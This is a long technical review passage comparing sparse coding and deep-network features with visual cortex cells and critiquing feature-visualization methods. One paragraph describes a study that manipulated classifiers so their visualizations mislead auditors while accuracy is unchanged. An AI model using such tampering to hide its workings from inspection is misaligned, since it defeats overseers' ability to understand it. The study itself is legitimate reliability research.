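Ringach did not conclude that the theories were wrong, because the filters a model predicts depend on its training images, preprocessing and algorithm, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. Ringach published the measurements as a benchmark for later models.

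### Sparse coding models fitted to the benchmark

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the missing variety to the kind of sparseness in Olshausen and Field's model. Its cost makes large activity expensive but lets many units stay slightly active. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price θ for every active unit:

E = ½ Σ (x − x̂)² + θ × (number of active units)

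If every basis function has length 1, switching on a unit with activity a can lower the first term by at most a²/2. This outweighs the penalty θ only if |a| exceeds √(2θ), which is about 0.79 at their setting of θ = 0.31, so weaker activity disappears. The network uses very few units for each patch, so each unit learns from a small and narrowly selected group of patches. They gave this as the reason for the network's more varied shapes.

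The study compared 146 monkey cells with 447 units from the new model and 302 from Olshausen and Field's. The older model produced edge detectors but no blobs and no fields with many stripes, while the new one produced all three. The new model matched the cells less closely on symmetry. Real cells tend to be either symmetric or antisymmetric across their stripes, and the model exaggerated this grouping.

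Rehn and Sommer tried values of θ across several orders of magnitude and kept, for each model, the one whose receptive fields came closest to the monkey data. Their claim that their model "accurately predicts" the distribution of shapes therefore rests on a fit to known data, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The comparison between the two models is still fair because both were tuned the same way, and spot checks suggested that finer adjustment would have changed little.

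Neither model explained how a brain could learn such filters, because changing one connection required information about many other units. *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) introduced a model without this requirement. Its units emit spikes, and each connection changes using only its own strength and the activity at its two ends. When a unit fires, its weights move towards the current patch. Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together more often than independent units would, and a unit's firing threshold rises when it fires above a target rate of 0.05 spikes per image. The paper proves that when activity is sparse and uncorrelated, this procedure approximately minimises the same reconstruction error as the earlier models.

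Zylberberg and colleagues trained a network of 1,536 units and reported the same three kinds of receptive field as in macaque V1: small unoriented fields, Gabor-like fields and elongated edge detectors. Before comparing the units with the monkey cells, they removed those centred too near the edge of the patch and those for which the squared error of the Gabor fit exceeded half the squared size of the receptive field, which left 299 units (19%). For the monkey data, they raised the error limit from 0.5 to 0.8 because noise in the recordings makes a fit look worse, and kept 116 of 250 cells.

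Each exclusion is reasonable. A field that runs off the patch has no reliable shape, and units near the edge are common in a small patch. However, Zylberberg and colleagues point out that some fields, such as those with a bright centre and a dark ring, are excluded because no Gabor function describes them. Since these fields are left out for both the model and the monkey, the comparison can't show whether the two contain them in equal numbers.

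### Angles and area V2

The deeper layers of a network should be compared with a later visual area than V1, so in 2008 Lee and colleagues turned to V2, the next area. They used a study by Ito and Komatsu of how macaque V2 cells respond to angles. Each stimulus is a pair of lines meeting at a point, and the set covers the combinations of two line directions. A cell's responses, arranged in a square grid, form its angle profile. The profile has a single small spot if the cell responds only to one particular angle, and a stripe if it responds whenever one line has the right direction, because the other line can vary freely.

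Lee and colleagues showed the same kinds of angles to their two-layer sparse network. They moved the stimuli across the 14 × 14 patch to find where each second-layer unit responded most, and took all further measurements there. Because white lines on black are very unlike the training photographs, they also had to choose a contrast. They set it so that the strongest 0.5% of single-bar stimuli drove first-layer units above half their maximum. After dropping the units that preferred blurry patterns, they compared five distributions with the monkey data: the preferred angle, and how much a unit tolerated changes to its main line, its other line, the width of the angle and the orientation of the whole figure.

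They judged, without a statistical test, that the model matched "fairly well" along many of these dimensions. The clearest comparison is for near-right angles, from 60 to 120 degrees. Ito and Komatsu had found that 22% of monkey cells preferred these angles, compared with 17% in the sparse network and 2% in the ordinary network.

The range covers 60 of 180 degrees, so about a third of units would fall into it if their preferred angles were spread evenly. The sparse units and the cells both fell into it less often than that, so these percentages do not show that the network or the monkey specialises in corners. The gap between the two networks is the informative result, because here the comparison with the brain separated models whose first-layer pictures could look alike.

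In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tested the units with single bars, angles, stars with three arms, arcs and circles. Many units responded mainly to one class of shape. More of them preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and few preferred stars, as in Hegdé and Van Essen's recordings from V2. Lee and colleagues wrote that the match "by no means indicates that the cortex is a sparse RBM" (restricted Boltzmann machine), and thought it more likely that contours and corners are basic to the statistics of natural images.

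### K-means passes the same test

Results from a much simpler algorithm, K-means, soon supported that caution. K-means sorts patches into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each patch to the nearest cluster centre, moving every centre to the average of its patches, and repeating. In *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) instead assigned each patch to its L nearest centres. A unit's output is 1 if the patch belongs to its cluster and 0 otherwise.

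They trained 200 such units on 14 × 14 patches with L = 3 and obtained edge detectors. A second layer of 200 units, trained on the outputs of the first with L = 10, contained many corners and junctions. On the same five measures, the second layer's distributions resembled both the monkey data and those of the sparse network. K-means also trained much faster than the sparse network. The first layer took 69 seconds rather than 2,537, and the second took 43 seconds rather than 2,693.

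Hu and colleagues retrained the sparse network and showed that the resemblance depends on the settings. When they aimed for second-layer units that were active 2% of the time, the second layer looked much like the first. At 3% and 4%, it began to show corners and junctions. They concluded that a V2-like result needs a nonlinear step after the first layer and a second layer that is not too sparse. Very different algorithms can meet both conditions.

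### Why so many algorithms pass

The list of successful methods is even longer for V1. Hu and colleagues name sparse coding, ICA, sparse restricted Boltzmann machines, autoencoders and K-means. Rehn and Sommer add methods for finding features that change slowly over time and methods for finding a code unaffected by shifts and changes of scale.

*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) offers an explanation. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. For a unit with weights w and input x, a nonlinear version changes the weights in proportion to

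x f(w·x)

where f is a curved function. The paper shows that sparse coding, ICA and models of changing connections between neurons can all take this form, and that a broad class of functions f produces oriented receptive fields from natural images.

If f is linear, the average change in w is the covariance matrix of the data times w. On whitened data this is proportional to w, so it favours no direction. A nonlinear f makes the change also depend on the structure that remains after whitening, which in photographs favours edges. The methods on the list therefore respond to the same property of the data in slightly different ways, so their agreement is much less surprising than it would be if their successes were independent.

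A match with cortical cells is weak evidence for any one model if most other models would match too. Suppose that nine out of ten wrong theories of V1 would produce Gabor-like filters, and that the right one certainly would. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of a theory by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A failure to match is more informative. Principal components are visibly different from V1 receptive fields, Olshausen and Field's model did not reproduce Ringach's distribution of shapes, and the ordinary Boltzmann machine did not match the V2 data on angles. A stricter comparison can separate models, but once its data are public, researchers can adjust the next model until it passes.

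### How much orientation adds to efficiency

Another argument for taking the match seriously was that, if oriented filters are the most efficient way to code natural images, a brain and an algorithm might both have arrived at them for that reason. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much oriented filters improve coding efficiency.

ICA is designed to reduce the multi-information, which is the sum of the entropies of the separate outputs minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the outputs are independent. The joint entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions, but a linear transformation that preserves volume leaves it unchanged, so the researchers only needed to compare the sums of the separate entropies. They used the colour photographs on which earlier work had reported the largest advantage for ICA, more than 100%, and cut them into patches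 of 7 × 7 pixels.

The baseline method whitened the patches and then rotated them at random, which gives filters with no recognisable structure. On grey patches, this removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per dimension. ICA, with its oriented filters, removed a further 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of the total. The extra gain was 3.2% on colour patches and stayed at around 3% for larger patches.

ICA did worse than principal components in a test closer to image compression. The researchers rounded the outputs of each transformation, rebuilt the patches from them, and compared how much information each transformation needed for a given error. Principal components needed up to 1 bit less per dimension.

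They also fitted a model that ignores the shape of the filters. It makes the probability of a whitened patch depend only on the patch's overall contrast (the length of its vector of values), so rotating the filters doesn't change the result. The model has two parameters, whereas ICA has 10,440 for colour patches of this size. Yet on grey patches it improved on random whitening by 0.29 bits per dimension, compared with 0.09 for ICA, and it also did better than ICA on colour patches.

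These results concern linear models with no more filters than pixels and don't rule out a larger benefit in other models. Eichhorn and colleagues had not tested Olshausen and Field's version, which has more features than pixels and allows for noise. In preliminary work, Eichhorn's group combined oriented filters with divisive normalisation, which scales down each response according to the overall level of activity. The combination gave an improvement of about 10%, but normalisation alone was only 2% worse. Orientation might also matter for tasks that have little to do with reproducing pixels, such as working out the shape of a solid object.

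Oriented filters are the best solution to ICA's problem, but filters that look like noise score almost as well. A good score is therefore little reason to expect recognisable filters, and vice versa. This makes it less puzzling that Erhan and colleagues' Boltzmann machine reconstructed photographs well with filters that did not look like edges.

A filter's close match with a simple cell in bandwidth and length also does not establish what the unit detects. Simple cells were well documented, but physiologists had not agreed on what their activity means. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf list several accounts of these cells, including detectors of edges and lines, general-purpose filters that balance precision in position and frequency, and parts of a sparse code. Ten years later, Eichhorn and colleagues still found no conclusive explanation of what orientation selectivity is for.

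## Computing the input that a unit prefers

A unit above the first layer has no filter on the pixels, and a weighted sum of the filters below it leaves out the nonlinearity between the layers. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues proposed treating the unit's activation as a function of the image and searching for the image that maximizes it, a method they called activation maximization. It requires only a gradient, so it works on almost any trained network, and researchers still use it. However, the resulting image shows what the unit responds to most strongly, and the unit can also respond strongly to many other things.

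### Climbing to the maximum

Let h(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for the input x, with the trained weights fixed. The method looks for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, so fixing it at ρ limits the overall strength of the image. Without a limit the problem often has no solution, because a linear unit's weighted sum doubles whenever every pixel value doubles. Erhan and colleagues took h to be the unit's total input before the sigmoid is applied. The image that maximises this total also maximises the output, and the total keeps rising after the output has flattened near 1.

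They started from noise, drawing each pixel at random between 0 and 1. They then computed the gradient of h, which is how fast the activation changes as each pixel gets brighter, and moved the image a step in that direction. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of the training images, and they repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. The same step size worked for all the units in a layer. They let pixel values go outside the range of real digit images because restricting them gave worse results.

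For a first-layer unit, h(x) = w·x + b, where w is the filter. The product w·x equals ρ‖w‖ cos α, where α is the angle between the filter and the image. It is largest when α is zero, so the solution is x* = ρw/‖w‖, the filter rescaled to norm ρ. With w = (3, 4) and ρ = 1, x* is (0.6, 0.8) and the weighted sum is 5, whereas the image (1, 0) gives 3. The gradient is w everywhere, so each step adds a small multiple of the filter, and the rescaling shrinks the remaining noise.

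In deeper layers the gradient changes with the image, so the search has to recalculate it at every step. The unit's activation may also have several peaks, and the starting image determines which one the search reaches. If different starts led to different images, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging them, keeping the one that activates the unit most, or showing them all.

### Sampling with one unit held on

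Their second method works only for a model that can generate images, such as a deep belief network. To study a unit in layer j, they kept the first j layers and held that unit at 1 (on) throughout. Starting from random values, they repeatedly sampled layer j − 1 given layer j, then layer j given layer j − 1. Every 100 rounds, they passed the current values down through the network to produce an image. The collected images show what the model generates when the unit is on, and their average gives one picture per unit. The number of samples is almost the only setting, but the sampling can keep producing one kind of image and miss others.

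Bayes' rule connects the two methods:

p(unit on | x) = p(x | unit on) · p(unit on) / p(x)

Activation maximization looks, approximately, for the image x with the highest p(unit on | x), while sampling draws images from p(x | unit on). If the model generates nearly the same image whenever the unit is on, both methods return that image. Otherwise they can return different images, because p(unit on | x) is proportional to p(x | unit on) divided by p(x). Suppose image A has a probability of 0.01 and turns the unit on half the time, while image B has a probability of 0.0001 and turns it on 90% of the time. Sampling returns A about 56 times as often as B (0.005 against 0.00009), but B is the better answer for activation maximization.

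In the experiments, samples from the deep belief network looked like plausible digits or patches, and the average for a digit unit looked like one digit or two digits superimposed. Activation maximization produced images that looked more like parts of digits or patches. Erhan and colleagues thought these parts might describe a unit more accurately, since a whole sampled digit also reflects all the other units that helped to generate it. They regarded the methods as complementary. With activation maximization, the researcher sees a feature and has to imagine examples of it, whereas sampling provides examples whose common feature the researcher has to identify.

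### What the experiments found

Erhan and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers. They trained some on 2.5 million elastically distorted MNIST digits and others on whitened 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have many peaks. They concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or a unit's activation tends to have one dominant peak.

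The published evidence for this is limited. The paper shows the results of different starts for only four units per dataset, all from the third layer of the autoencoder, and doesn't report how much the final activations differed. The starts were also less varied than "random" suggests. If pixels are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average product of two independent pixels is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between two starting images is about 0.75, which is an angle of about 41 degrees. Two directions chosen uniformly at random in 144 or 784 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. All nine searches therefore began in the same region and were less likely to reach peaks elsewhere.

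Erhan and colleagues separately tested whether each computed pattern excited only its own unit. They fed the pattern for unit i into the network, recorded the output of every unit j, and arranged the results in a square grid. They normalised the columns so that units which respond to almost everything would not dominate. The strongest values lay along the diagonal, where i equals j, so the patterns were mostly specific to their units. This is better evidence than the pictures alone, since a search that produced the same generic texture for every unit would have failed this test. But the test used only computed patterns, so a unit could pass and still respond strongly to several quite different kinds of photograph.

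Some third-layer patterns for digits resembled "pseudo-digits", and for photographs, some units in the autoencoder's second and third layers seemed to detect corners. Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure, so they compared the methods by eye and found that activation maximization tended to give sharper patterns.

Both new methods failed on patches of 20 × 20 pixels. Different starting points no longer led to a single maximum, and the samples for one unit fell into so many groups that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the methods had worked earlier because digits and small patches are simple data. They doubted that a higher-layer unit would still have a simple description for larger images, though they hoped that convolutional networks would help.

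### Why agreement between starts can mislead

Even perfect agreement between starts would not establish that a unit has one meaning. Consider a unit with two inputs,

h(x) = 1.1·x₁² + x₂², with x₁² + x₂² = 1

The gradient is (2.2x₁, 2x₂). A step of size 0.5 multiplies x₁ by 2.1 and x₂ by 2, and rescaling to length 1 leaves their ratio unchanged, so the ratio of x₁ to x₂ grows by 5% with each step. If x₁ starts at a tenth of x₂, it is ten times x₂ after about 95 steps. Every search ends at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), except those that start at the two points where x₁ is exactly zero. If all the starting values are positive, as Erhan and colleagues' were, every search ends at (1, 0).

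Nine identical pictures of x₁ would suggest a detector for x₁. Yet h is 1.1 at that peak and 1 for pure x₂, so the unit responds 91% as strongly to x₂, and at least that strongly to any mixture of the two. If x₁ and x₂ are stripes of the same width, shifted by a quarter of a period, the unit responds to the stripes almost regardless of their position. The picture would show them in one position only. (Quadratic units like this one also allow an exact calculation of their best stimuli and of the changes they tolerate.)

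In trained networks, too, an image can change a lot without changing a unit's activation. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studied 12 output units of an image classifier, each for one category, starting from ten photographs that activated each unit strongly. The method searched for images whose pixels differed as much as possible from the photograph's while the unit's activation stayed the same. It found images that differed substantially from each starting photograph. It also found images that silenced the unit but were still fairly close to the photograph. A unit's best image is therefore a poor guide to which changes affect its activation.

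The image that maximizes a unit's activation also may not show how much of a pattern the unit requires. Activation maximization, like a weighted sum, yields the same corner for the corner detector described earlier and for the unit that responds to either bar alone. The two units differ only in their constant, which does not affect which image gives the highest total.

### From digits to photographs of a thousand classes

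In 2012 researchers used the method to compute a face image from a large unsupervised network. A year later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Labels made the choice of unit easy, because each category had its own output unit. They searched for an image I that maximises

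S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the score of the category and λ sets the price of a strong image. This replaces the fixed length with a penalty. For a linear score w·I the solution is w/(2λ), so the picture is again the filter, with λ controlling its contrast. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result.

They maximised a category's raw score instead of the probability that the network assigns to it. The probability depends on all 1,000 scores, so a search can raise it by lowering the scores of the other categories, and pictures made that way were less clear. The category images were somewhat recognisable, and a single picture often combined several aspects of an object's appearance.

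A photograph has far more pixels than an image of a digit, so the search has more ways to raise the activation. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described the usual results as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repeated patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. They tentatively attributed the fine patterns to uneven activations in the first layer. In the networks they examined, the five edge filters for the coarsest detail had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds must give the fine filters larger weights, and the gradient passes back through those weights, so each step changes fine detail too much. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) identified layers that skip or pool positions as another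 likely cause, because they produce a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

### How a prior shapes the picture

To obtain readable pictures, researchers added a prior, meaning a preference for some images over others that does not come from the unit. Yosinski and colleagues alternated each gradient step with an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η · ∂h/∂x)

where η is the step size. They combined four such operations. One shrank all pixel values, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. Another blurred the image. The other two set pixels to zero if their values were small or if they contributed little to the activation, so that the background stayed empty.

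No theory specified how strong each operation should be, so Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of strengths, looked at them, and chose four combinations that complemented one another. These four gave visibly different styles for the same gorilla unit, some with fine detail, some smooth, and some with only sparse outlines. For each of the other categories, they selected four interpretable images, and they described the images of inner units as "hand picked". They also published an image for every filter in all five convolutional layers, so readers can check the selection. It is safer to draw the units at random and add an untrained network for comparison, as *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) did.

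The influence of a prior is easy to calculate for the two-direction unit. Suppose x₁ is a fine texture and x₂ a broad shape, and that the prior subtracts 0.2x₁² to discourage fine detail. The search then maximises 0.9x₁² + x₂², and almost every start ends at x₂ instead of x₁. This mild prior changes the picture from texture to shape, although the unit still responds more strongly to the texture. The picture does show something the unit responds to, but a reader who sees only the picture can't tell how much the prior affected the choice.

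Olah and colleagues ordered priors by strength. With no prior, the result is mostly noise to which the network responds strongly. Penalties on fine detail reduce the noise but also discourage real edges. A gentler technique is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern of one-pixel stripes reverses when it moves by one pixel, so its gains tend to cancel over many steps, while a broad edge hardly changes. They used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees in a search of 2,560 steps. They also searched over waves of different widths, scaled to equal energy, instead of separate pixels. This leaves the peaks where they are but can change which one the search reaches.

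The strongest priors come from a second network that has learned what photographs look like. They produce the most realistic images, but Olah and colleagues acknowledged that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the prior. The most extreme constraint is to use only real photographs, which guarantees realism but brings back accidental associations. If a unit detects a dog's ear, the photographs that activate it most strongly will also show the rest of the dog, which a computed image can in principle leave out.

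Olah and colleagues also tried to find more than one peak in a unit's activation by computing several images at once and rewarding differences among them. Without this reward, the image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With it, one image had upward curves and some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur-like texture. Real photographs broadly confirmed this. The images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. However, rewarding differences can also introduce irrelevant details, including eyes.

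Yosinski and colleagues had found a similar mixture with a live camera. One channel responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of the camera. The images computed by activation maximization partly showed this response to flowers, although the nine training images that activated the channel most contained none.

### Tests of reliability

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the method in three ways. First, they altered trained image classifiers so that the computed pictures showed patterns unrelated to how the units respond to photographs. In one network, the pictures for the whole output layer became misleading, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units of a layer yielded nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy. The images in the search look nothing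 like photographs, so a network can treat the two differently. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that such tampering would be common, but concluded that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, should not rely on computed pictures of a model that somebody else trained.

They then tested whether an ordinary network also processes computed pictures and photographs differently. For each category of a standard classifier, they compared the activations from a computed picture with those from photographs of the same category, in every layer. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The computed pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In the middle layers, for example, the activations from a computed cat were no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than the activations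 from a photograph of a pizza were. The scores rose only in the last third.

They argued from this that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, which is somewhat too strong, because it compares the activity of whole layers. A picture filled with cat ears on a strange background could activate most units differently from a photograph and still excite the cat unit through the same features that real cats excite. The low scores are still a serious warning, because anyone who makes such pictures assumes that they activate the network much as natural images do.

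The third part is mathematical. Geirhos and colleagues studied how well a function can be predicted everywhere from its largest and smallest values and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range, and they proved that for neural networks in general no method can guarantee a smaller error. This is because functions can share the same extremes and still differ elsewhere. For example, if x₁ and x₂ can each range from 0 to 1, the linear units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

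Erhan and colleagues' first-layer case avoids this problem because they fixed the length of the image instead of the range of each pixel. On the sphere of such images, the best input of a linear unit points along its filter, and the unit's highest and lowest values together give the filter's length and the constant. Deeper units have no such guarantee. The theorem is about the worst case, so it proves that a picture alone can't rule out that it is misleading, but not that pictures of trained networks usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

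### Work from 2025 and 2026

A simple check is to give the computed picture of a category back to the network and see how the network classifies it. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) did this for five image classifiers and three methods that work on all of them. The Fourier method is the search over waves from *Feature Visualization*. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of each wave at that of a typical photograph and adjusts only the positions. VITAL, their own method, adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, instead of maximising the activation.

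| Pictures that the network assigned to the intended category | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

With 1,000 categories, chance would be 0.1%, so the older pictures do contain information about their category. But on four of the five networks, most of them scored higher for some other category than for the intended one, even though the search had maximised the intended category's score. This can happen because the search can raise the scores of several categories at once.

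VITAL succeeds partly because its reference images for a category are real photographs of that category, so a picture that reproduces their activations will naturally pass as a member. For inner units, the references are the real image patches that excite the unit most. The results look clearer, and 58 participants in a user study rated them higher than the alternatives, but the images are no longer independent of the photographs. Newer methods rely even more on learned priors. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses a generator trained on photographs to produce preferred images for brain regions and network units without a separate search for each image.

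Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state exactly how a prior enters. Maximising h(x) − λR(x), where R is any penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(h(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor is the distribution of images that the penalty implies, whether or not anyone intended it. The most probable image under a distribution can be very unlike a typical one. For whitened patches of 144 pixels that follow a bell curve in every direction, the most probable patch is uniform grey, with length 0, while nearly all patches have a length close to 12.

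They instead draw several images from p(x) · exp(βh(x)), where p is a learned model of photographs and β sets how strongly the unit's activation h(x) counts. This resembles sampling with a unit held on, but it works for networks that can't generate images. They applied it to latents from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on an image network, and in a small blinded test raters found the results clearer than those of MACO. They acknowledge that favoring natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns to which the network does respond.

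In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) computed images for a large modern model that predicts brain activity from video, and they used no learned prior. They ran the search from five starting points for each of seven visual areas. For the area that responds to faces, all five images contained facial features, but the arrangement differed each time. This agreement is weaker than what Erhan and colleagues reported for small patches. The strongest image raised the predicted activity to 0.339, while the one face photograph they tried reached 0.080.

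Bladon and Bent also published the full set of responses across areas, which makes the images' selectivity easier to check than a grid of grey squares would. In five of seven cases, the image excited its target area most. The image for V2 excited V1 slightly more (0.158 against 0.138), and the image for V3 excited V4 more (0.251 against 0.179). These two exceptions occurred even though the search rewarded activity in the target area and penalised activity elsewhere. Bladon and Bent had added the penalty because simple maximisation tended to excite many areas together.

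The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so Bladon and Bent advise choosing representative images by eye. In their figure, they replaced one of the five faces with the clearest one their method had ever produced, and they say so in the caption. Choosing this way makes figures more readable, but it means researchers select the results readers see based on their own idea of what a face area should prefer.

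## The most activating real images and the face neuron of 2012

Researchers can avoid the strange patterns of computed images by looking only at real ones. They run every image in a collection through the network, record a unit's activation for each, and print the few with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating examples. This method needs no gradient or prior, and it works just as well for text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how networks work internally, calls it the simplest way to explain what activates part of a network. In 2012, the method helped support one of the best-known results in unsupervised feature learning, a unit that responded to human faces in a network trained without labels.

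### What the top images leave out

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues considered visualizing each unit with the real images that activated it most, before they turned to computed images. They did not know how many images to keep for each unit, or how to work out what the images had in common. They also pointed out that perhaps only part of each image causes the high activation, and that it is hard to tell which part by looking.

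The ranking also depends on the collection. If a unit responds to wheels and the collection contains only portraits, the top images might be people with round glasses, and a reader may conclude that the unit detects glasses. Even with a suitable collection, a short list can omit half of what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit's output is between 9 and 10 for each of 500 cats and between 8 and 9 for each of 500 cars. Then the top 9 images, and even the top 500, are all cats.

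Most figures show no images from the middle of a unit's activation range. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give an example of what this can conceal. They recorded how units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, responded to 721,536 photographs. Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of its top 60 images showed the same object, so this unit met their criterion. But the collection contained 1,182 other photographs of monarch butterflies, and their activations covered the whole range. The average for all the butterflies was 39, the maximum was 95, and 72 butterflies did not activate the unit at all.

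Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated monarch butterflies from everything else. More than 99% of the photographs above it were not of monarch butterflies. This figure looks worse than it is because only one photograph in 581 showed a monarch butterfly, so if just 10% of the other photographs passed the threshold, they would outnumber the butterflies by 58 to 1. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than in other categories, which is a much weaker claim than the top 60 images suggest.

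Top images also can't show how broad a unit's category is. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that detects pets is active for the dogs and the cat, but "pet" and "animal" both describe all three pictures. Telling the two descriptions apart requires counting the pictures that fit a description but don't activate the unit. Dividing the number of pictures that activate the unit and fit the description by the number that do at least one of these gives 3/3 for "pet" and 3/6 for "animal".

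Oikarinen and Weng (2024) add in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect on the network. Inputs that activate the unit more weakly are often very different from the top ones, which don't reliably predict them.

### Showing which part of an image matters

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, partly solved the problem of finding which part of an image activates a feature. They studied a classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. For each feature map (the outputs of one filter at all positions), they showed the nine strongest activations, each with the image patch that caused it and a reconstruction of the structures the map responded to.

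To reconstruct the pattern that caused an activation, Zeiler and Fergus set all other activations in the layer to zero and worked backwards through the network. The network's pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so they recorded that value's position and put it back there. They then set negative values to zero, applied flipped versions of the layer's filters, and repeated these steps until they reached the pixels. For one feature map, the nine image patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed grass in the background of each.

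Zeiler and Fergus chose the maps in their main figure at random, but the reconstructions are easy to read too much into. They reuse the positions recorded from each image, so they always resemble a piece of it. To check the reconstructions, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three photographs. The strongest map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction. In one photograph, the strongest map responded to text on a car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. So even a correct account of what excites a unit may reveal little about what the network bases its answer on.

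### A network trained on ten million video frames

In 2009, Lee and colleagues learned object parts from photographs that were already sorted into categories. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used unsorted images instead. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and reduced it to 200 × 200 pixels. To estimate how common faces were, they ran a standard face detector on 100,000 random patches of 60 × 60 pixels, and it found faces in fewer than 3%.

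Their network was a sparse autoencoder with three identical stages. In each stage, filters covered small regions of the input (18 × 18 pixels in the first stage), and pooling units combined the outputs of neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Local contrast normalization then subtracted the average nearby activity and divided the result by the overall strength of that activity. Unlike a convolutional network, the network had separate weights at each position. It had a billion weights and took three days to train on 1,000 machines.

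For each input x, a stage minimises

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The first term is the reconstruction error, with W₁ holding the encoding weights and W₂ the decoding weights. In the second, Hⱼ adds up the squared filter outputs in pool j, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small constant. Two filters that each have an output of 1 add about 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty if they are in different pools, but only √2, or about 1.41, if they are in the same pool. Training therefore tends to put filters that are active together into the same pool. The pooled output then changes less when the input shifts from one filter's pattern to another's.

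Le and colleagues were interested in a conjecture from neuroscience that some brain cells respond to only one class of object, or even one person. Researchers informally call these cells "grandmother neurons". If a network could learn such a unit from unlabelled images, a baby could in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them.

### How they found the face neuron

The units of a trained autoencoder are not labelled by what they detect, so Le and colleagues searched for a face detector using 37,000 labelled test images, of which 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 23,974 were other pictures from ImageNet. For each unit, they recorded its responses to these images, placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest values, and used each threshold to classify the images as "face" or "no face". A unit's score was its accuracy at the best threshold,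 and they reported the unit with the highest score.

They repeated the procedure for human bodies and for cat faces, with the same proportion of positive examples.

| Images classified correctly | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit of the untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit of the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
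| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit, trained without contrast normalization | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit of the full trained network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

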